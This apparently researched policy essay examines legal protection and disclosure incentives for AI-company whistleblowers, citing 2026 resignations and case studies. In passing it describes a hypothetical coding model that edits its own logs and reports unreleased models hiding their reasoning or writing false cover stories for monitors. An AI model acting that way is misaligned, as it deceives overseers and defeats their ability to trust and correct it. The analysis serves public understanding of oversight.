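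| Who speaks | Protected for telling the newspaper? | Protected for telling officials instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | No, under SB 53 | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic danger |
| Owen | Possibly | Yes, if a designated regulator covers the subject; otherwise possibly |
| Marta | No | Not under California's whistleblower statutes |

SB 53 covers employees like Ines, but a newspaper is not on its list of recipients, so the company can dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and perhaps sue her. Luskin suggests that California's common-law claim for wrongful discharge might help AI staff. Ines could argue that her dismissal violated the public policy behind SB 53. The company would answer that the Legislature chose who could receive reports and left out the press, and a judge might well agree.

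If Ines had gone to the attorney general, the virus test would have fallen within the definition of catastrophic risk, provided she could reasonably connect it to harm on the required scale. A test of whether the model helped a human hacker attack hospitals would have been harder to fit, because the cyberattack part of the definition covers attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If she had reported to the attorney general on Monday and spoken to the newspaper on Friday, the company would have had to show that it would have dismissed her for the newspaper interview alone. It probably could have if it had dismissed other people for similar leaks.

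Owen has the best chance. If he raised his concern with his manager a month earlier and nothing changed, he has met one of the preconditions for going to the press. A tribunal would then consider how serious the danger was, how the company had responded, and whether a newspaper was a reasonable choice. If he won, his confidentiality clause would not apply to that disclosure, and his compensation would be uncapped. If he were dismissed, he would have seven days to ask for an order to keep his pay running until the hearing. He would have to decide whether to speak long before he knew if the law protected him.

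Marta knows as much about the test as Ines, and the company can simply end her contract. In New York, the state's whistleblower law could protect her if she reported the danger to a public body, and the federal bill would protect a report to Congress if her concern met its terms. Neither would protect her for giving the interview. In Britain, she might count as a worker if the company hired her to do the testing personally and was not just a client of her business. She would then face the same legal test as Owen. A tester employed by an outside evaluator would usually have even less protection, since most of these laws concern what an employer does to its own staff.

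## How far the constraints reduce public warning

A count of public warnings doesn't show how many more people would have spoken under looser rules. A researcher who decides not to talk to a newspaper because the law would give her little protection leaves no record. In milder cases, the constraints can delay a warning or make it vague.

### Silence, delay and vagueness

If Ines, the hypothetical researcher whose coding model edited its own logs, never mentions the edits, customers trust the logs without knowing the risk. If she waits a year, until she has changed jobs, her warning may come too late to help them. If she says before the release only that current models worry her, people hear her in time but don't know which product to avoid.

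Delayed or vague warnings are easier to study than warnings that are never given. Readers can see what a vague warning leaves out. Once an incident becomes public, investigators can compare the date staff knew about it with the date the public heard.

A researcher could estimate how many incidents stay hidden with a method biologists use to count fish: mark some, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose victims and outside experts have exposed ten serious incidents at a company, and staff have separately exposed six, including two of those ten. Staff therefore exposed 20% of the incidents that outsiders did. If staff also exposed 20% of all incidents, the total would be 30. Together the two groups exposed 14 different incidents, so 16 would still be hidden.

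This method assumes that staff are equally likely to reveal any incident. But an employee has less reason to risk revealing an incident if she expects a victim to announce it anyway. This would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The estimate also would not show why people stayed silent.

Joe Benton, who had led an Anthropic team studying how to supervise models smarter than people, said the public learned of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face only because the AI agents had reached the open internet. He added that a company could lose control of a system without the public knowing, according to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026).

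### Who spoke in 2026, and what they revealed

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

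Most of Robinson's essay was a judgement about culture, but he also gave facts that someone with access could check. In 华尔街见闻's retelling, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one training run after a monitoring system raised the alarm. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, was much vaguer when he resigned in February. According to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, he wrote in a letter on X that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make an organisation's values guide its actions. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, was more specific in The New York Times, but she criticised plans for advertising in ChatGPT that were already public.

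Alex Turner gave far more detail about Google DeepMind. He worked in California, so the lifetime clause in DeepMind's British contracts probably did not bind him. He left after Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon in April, and that summer he published a long account of his attempts to stop it. He had drafted a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. By his account, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never did.

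Turner named executives and gave dates, which Google could confirm or dispute. He revealed no technical secrets and withheld the full text of a petition he had promised not to publish. During his internal campaign, he avoided talking to the press about it because he wanted to change the company from inside, so the public heard much of the story only after Google had signed. That delay came from his choice of tactics and did not require a contract restricting his speech.

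More than 600 Google staff had tried to stop the same contract by writing to the company's chief executive. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them arguing that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Newspapers had already reported the negotiations, so the staff could object without disclosing anything.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that the strongest unreleased models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for human monitors. Outsiders cannot test these claims without failure rates or transcripts. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its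 releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

| Who spoke | Still at the company? | Named? | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, February | Leaving | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Hitzig, February | Leaving | Yes | Advertising plans, already public |
| Google staff, April | Yes | Signed as a group | Negotiations, already public |
| Turner, summer | No | Yes | Dates, proposals and who received them |
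| Robinson, October | No | Yes | A few incidents |
| Axios sources, November | Some of them | No | Little without access to the models |

In this small group, current staff who spoke openly gave opinions or discussed public facts. New details came from people who had left or who stayed anonymous. One would expect this if confidentiality agreements mostly make warnings vaguer. But newspapers chose these cases, and people writing for the general public may leave out technical detail because few readers would follow it.

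Other current employees have also voiced concern publicly. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind research scientist, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In September Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Hours later Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

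Employees may now risk little by expressing general alarm, because company leaders express it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and his alignment lead quoted a line from his essay on X.

### Signs that people hold back

The people who spoke to Mills in November did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared something. They described tests of unreleased models, which their confidentiality agreements almost certainly cover, so they would have wanted anonymity in September too, before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI staff had posted their worries under their own names that month, but those posts were opinions. Anthropic's staff also spoke anonymously, although the dismissals were at OpenAI.

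Former staff did criticise the dismissals under their own names. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret. But he argued that OpenAI had said too little about what kind of information the three had mishandled, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported. OpenAI could no longer dismiss Achiam, so his criticism is weak evidence of how safe his former colleagues felt.

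*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why employees might censor themselves, even in a private interview, when an outside organisation reviews whether their AI company follows its own safety framework. They might fear punishment from managers or colleagues, believe that speaking would change nothing, or want to protect their pay. They might also worry about their confidentiality agreements, or that their answers would show the company knew of a danger and ignored it, which could help someone sue.

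Homewood and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people behaved more dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. They suggest that a successful launch or a rising company valuation could have a similar effect on AI staff. They base their argument on research into auditing and other workplaces, which makes self-censorship at AI companies plausible, but they do not measure it. Most of the causes they list would remain even if every company ended its confidentiality agreements.

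Some people who weren't bound by such agreements also kept quiet. Turner wrote that he asked prominent academics for public statements while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic in February 2026, and got little beyond remarks at a conference. He thought fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. He may have misread their motives, but people outside the companies can also have reasons to stay silent.

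A survey of AI company staff could separate these causes better than individual stories can. It would have to ask whether people knew of a risk that the public should have heard about, whether they told anyone outside the company, and if not, why not. For example, if 45 people said they had kept quiet, and 15 of them gave a contract as the main reason while 20 said they trusted colleagues to fix the problem, contracts would account for a third of the cases. The most frightened people might not reply, which was also a weakness of the Canadian survey of government scientists and would be a bigger problem here.

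Pollsters can ask employees whether they have kept a warning to themselves without exposing those who have. Each employee privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means. If 300 of 500 employees say yes, about 250 did so because of the coin. The other 50 came from the roughly 250 who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% of staff have kept a warning to themselves.

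### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what happened to whistleblowers in other fields. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent up to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports, and gave a range when the sources left some cases unclear.

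| What happened | Cases out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The person had at least a partly moral motive | At least 26 |
| The person held a grudge | At least 10 |
| The person had a financial motive | 8 |
| Someone retaliated | 17 to 20 |
| The person's career suffered | 13 to 17 |
| The person sought anonymity | 4 |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 15 |
| The last report went outside the organisation | At least 25 |

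Critics often had both a grudge and a moral motive, so an employer who shows that a critic is bitter has not shown that she is insincere. Some readers responded to Robinson's essay by demanding that people who quit AI companies on principle disclose how many shares they own or have sold. That information might help explain why someone spoke when she did, but it could not show whether OpenAI was careful enough.

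Beri and Baker describe the sample's serious limits. It includes only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing and became well known for it. Even if the lists were representative of all whistleblowers, with only 30 cases the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%. The figure could be too high, because a dramatic dismissal attracts more attention. It could also understate the retaliation that silent people faced, because those who expected the worst treatment may never have spoken.

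The same problem affects the findings on deterrents, because the sample could not include anyone whom legal threats had silenced completely. Fear of legal consequences was clearly present in only five cases, compared with 14 for social pressure and 13 for fear of retaliation, but these counts do not establish that the law frightens people less than their colleagues do. The 30 cases are better evidence of how speaking out can hurt a person than of how many people contracts silence.

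### Did the 2024 release loosen tongues?

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from a promise never to disparage the company. This looks like a natural experiment that lets researchers compare criticism from former staff with and without the promise. If the promise had kept people quiet, criticism should have risen after the release.

Twelve days after OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, seven of its former employees signed the open letter on the right to warn, at least five of them by name. The timing suggests that the release may have prompted the letter, but Daniel Kokotajlo had refused the terms and was already free to speak. The organisers had also probably started before the release, because they had to find signatories at two companies. Hitzig and Robinson left long after OpenAI had dropped the clause from its exit paperwork, so nobody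 can know whether they would have accepted the old terms and kept quiet.

A researcher could instead count the former employees who criticised OpenAI publicly in the year before the release and the year after. Even a doubling from 10 to 20 would have several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Worried former staff | Share who speak | Share of speakers whom the press notices |
|---|---|---|---|
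| Looser rules | 100 in both years | 10%, then 20% | 100% in both years |
| More worry | 100, then 200 | 10% in both years | 100% in both years |
| More press interest | 200 in both years | 10% in both years | 50%, then 100% |
| A mixture | 100, then 125 | 10%, then 16% | 100% in both years |

In every row, the number of visible critics rises from 10 to 20. The causes are especially hard to separate in the real case because the press reports that led OpenAI to release its former staff from speech constraints also gave them a new grievance and made journalists more eager to call them. All three changes happened within about a week.

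Comparing OpenAI with a similar company whose contracts did not change would help estimate the effect of the release. If the number of critics at that company rose by half, from 6 to 9, the same percentage growth at OpenAI would have raised its number from 10 to 15 without the release. The release would then explain 5 of the 20 critics. If OpenAI's number would instead have risen by the same three people, to 13, the release would explain 7. Anthropic would be a poor comparison because it began dropping its own clauses in June 2024. DeepMind might be a better one, since its British contracts did not change until 2026.

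The numbers would also be small. If 30 critics spoke out over two years and the underlying rate had not changed, 20 or more would fall in the second year by chance about one time in 20. Even that calculation assumes that people decide separately, whereas seven former colleagues who sign one letter are closer to one event than to seven.

The content of the criticism would be more informative than the number of critics. If the clause had been the main obstacle, opinions about public matters should have increased more than new disclosures, which confidentiality agreements still barred. Criticism should also have increased more among people who had signed the agreement containing the clause than among those who had refused. A first criticism in June 2024 from someone who had left the company in 2021 would be stronger evidence of the clause's effect than criticism from someone who had just resigned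 over a new dispute.

Warnings can also surge without any change in the rules. In September and early October 2026, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all spoke out. They included Coxon and Benton at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who left DeepMind's safety team and said he thought AI was more than 20% likely to escape human control. The timing is better explained by a run of alarming incidents and very fast progress in AI, since the three companies had not loosened their contracts together. Contracts may still have kept many others silent, even if some employees became frightened enough to accept a risk that had deterred them a year earlier.

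### What followed the warnings

The clearest results came when people complained about the speech constraints themselves. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms within days of the first press report, and Google changed its contracts for new recruits after DeepMind staff protested. Both companies could fix the problem easily by deleting a paragraph. Legislators have since included whistleblower protection in California's AI law and in a proposed federal bill, and the 2024 open letter probably helped put the subject on their agenda. Other campaigners wanted the same protection, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

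Warnings about AI itself have been less effective. Reports that Google had signed the Pentagon contract appeared on the same day as Bloomberg's story about the staff letter. Earlier, in March, Google and OpenAI researchers, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The brief made some in the government more reluctant to rely on Google, according to the New York Times, but the Pentagon still signed the contract.

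Coxon's resignation started a wider debate, during which Amodei published a plan for developing AI more cautiously, according to Сизов (2026) in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. AI company leaders then signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump. Amodei's plan came only about three days after the resignation, so he may well have been working on it already. Coxon and the summer's security incidents probably both added to the pressure for the pledge.

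Constantin reported in the article on Robinson's resignation that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson's essay appeared that same week, too late to have caused the cancellation.

### Whether quieter routes do more

The Astra decision supports the view that internal channels and outside evaluators matter more than public statements. A manager can stop a launch the same day, and an employee who raises a concern internally can show the manager all the evidence without breaking a contract. Turner, a harsh critic of Google, acknowledged that the company had stopped bidding for a military drone project, and took this as a sign that its internal ethics review sometimes works.

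Outside evaluators can provide information that neither managers nor the public had. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. METR told the public how Anthropic's private and public risk reports differed. Benton and Engels left AI companies to join METR in September. Benton said he wanted to work from outside to make sure the public understood the risks.

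Turner's own proposal failed, though. Legal experts had praised it, but Google still signed a contract without binding limits. Several people who spoke to Mills thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, but at least 25 of the 30 eventually reported it externally. This suggests that internal reporting often fails, but the sample exaggerates the failures because employees whose managers fix the problem don't become famous whistleblowers.

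Internal channels for raising concerns may work partly because employees can go public. Suppose delaying a launch to investigate a concern would cost a company $5 million, and a public scandal would cost it $100 million. If there is an 8% chance that an ignored employee will speak out, ignoring her has an expected cost of $8 million, and a manager who cares only about money will delay the launch. If a strict contract cuts the chance to 2%, the expected cost falls to $2 million, and the manager will go ahead with the launch.

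If employees raised ten such concerns a year, the manager under the looser contract would investigate all ten, and nobody would need to go public. Under the strict contract, she would ignore all ten, and one employee would speak out publicly every five years on average. The company with the strict contract would therefore produce more public warnings, although its staff had less power to prevent harm. It would also save $5 million each time a concern was mistaken, so it might sincerely believe that its contract did no damage.
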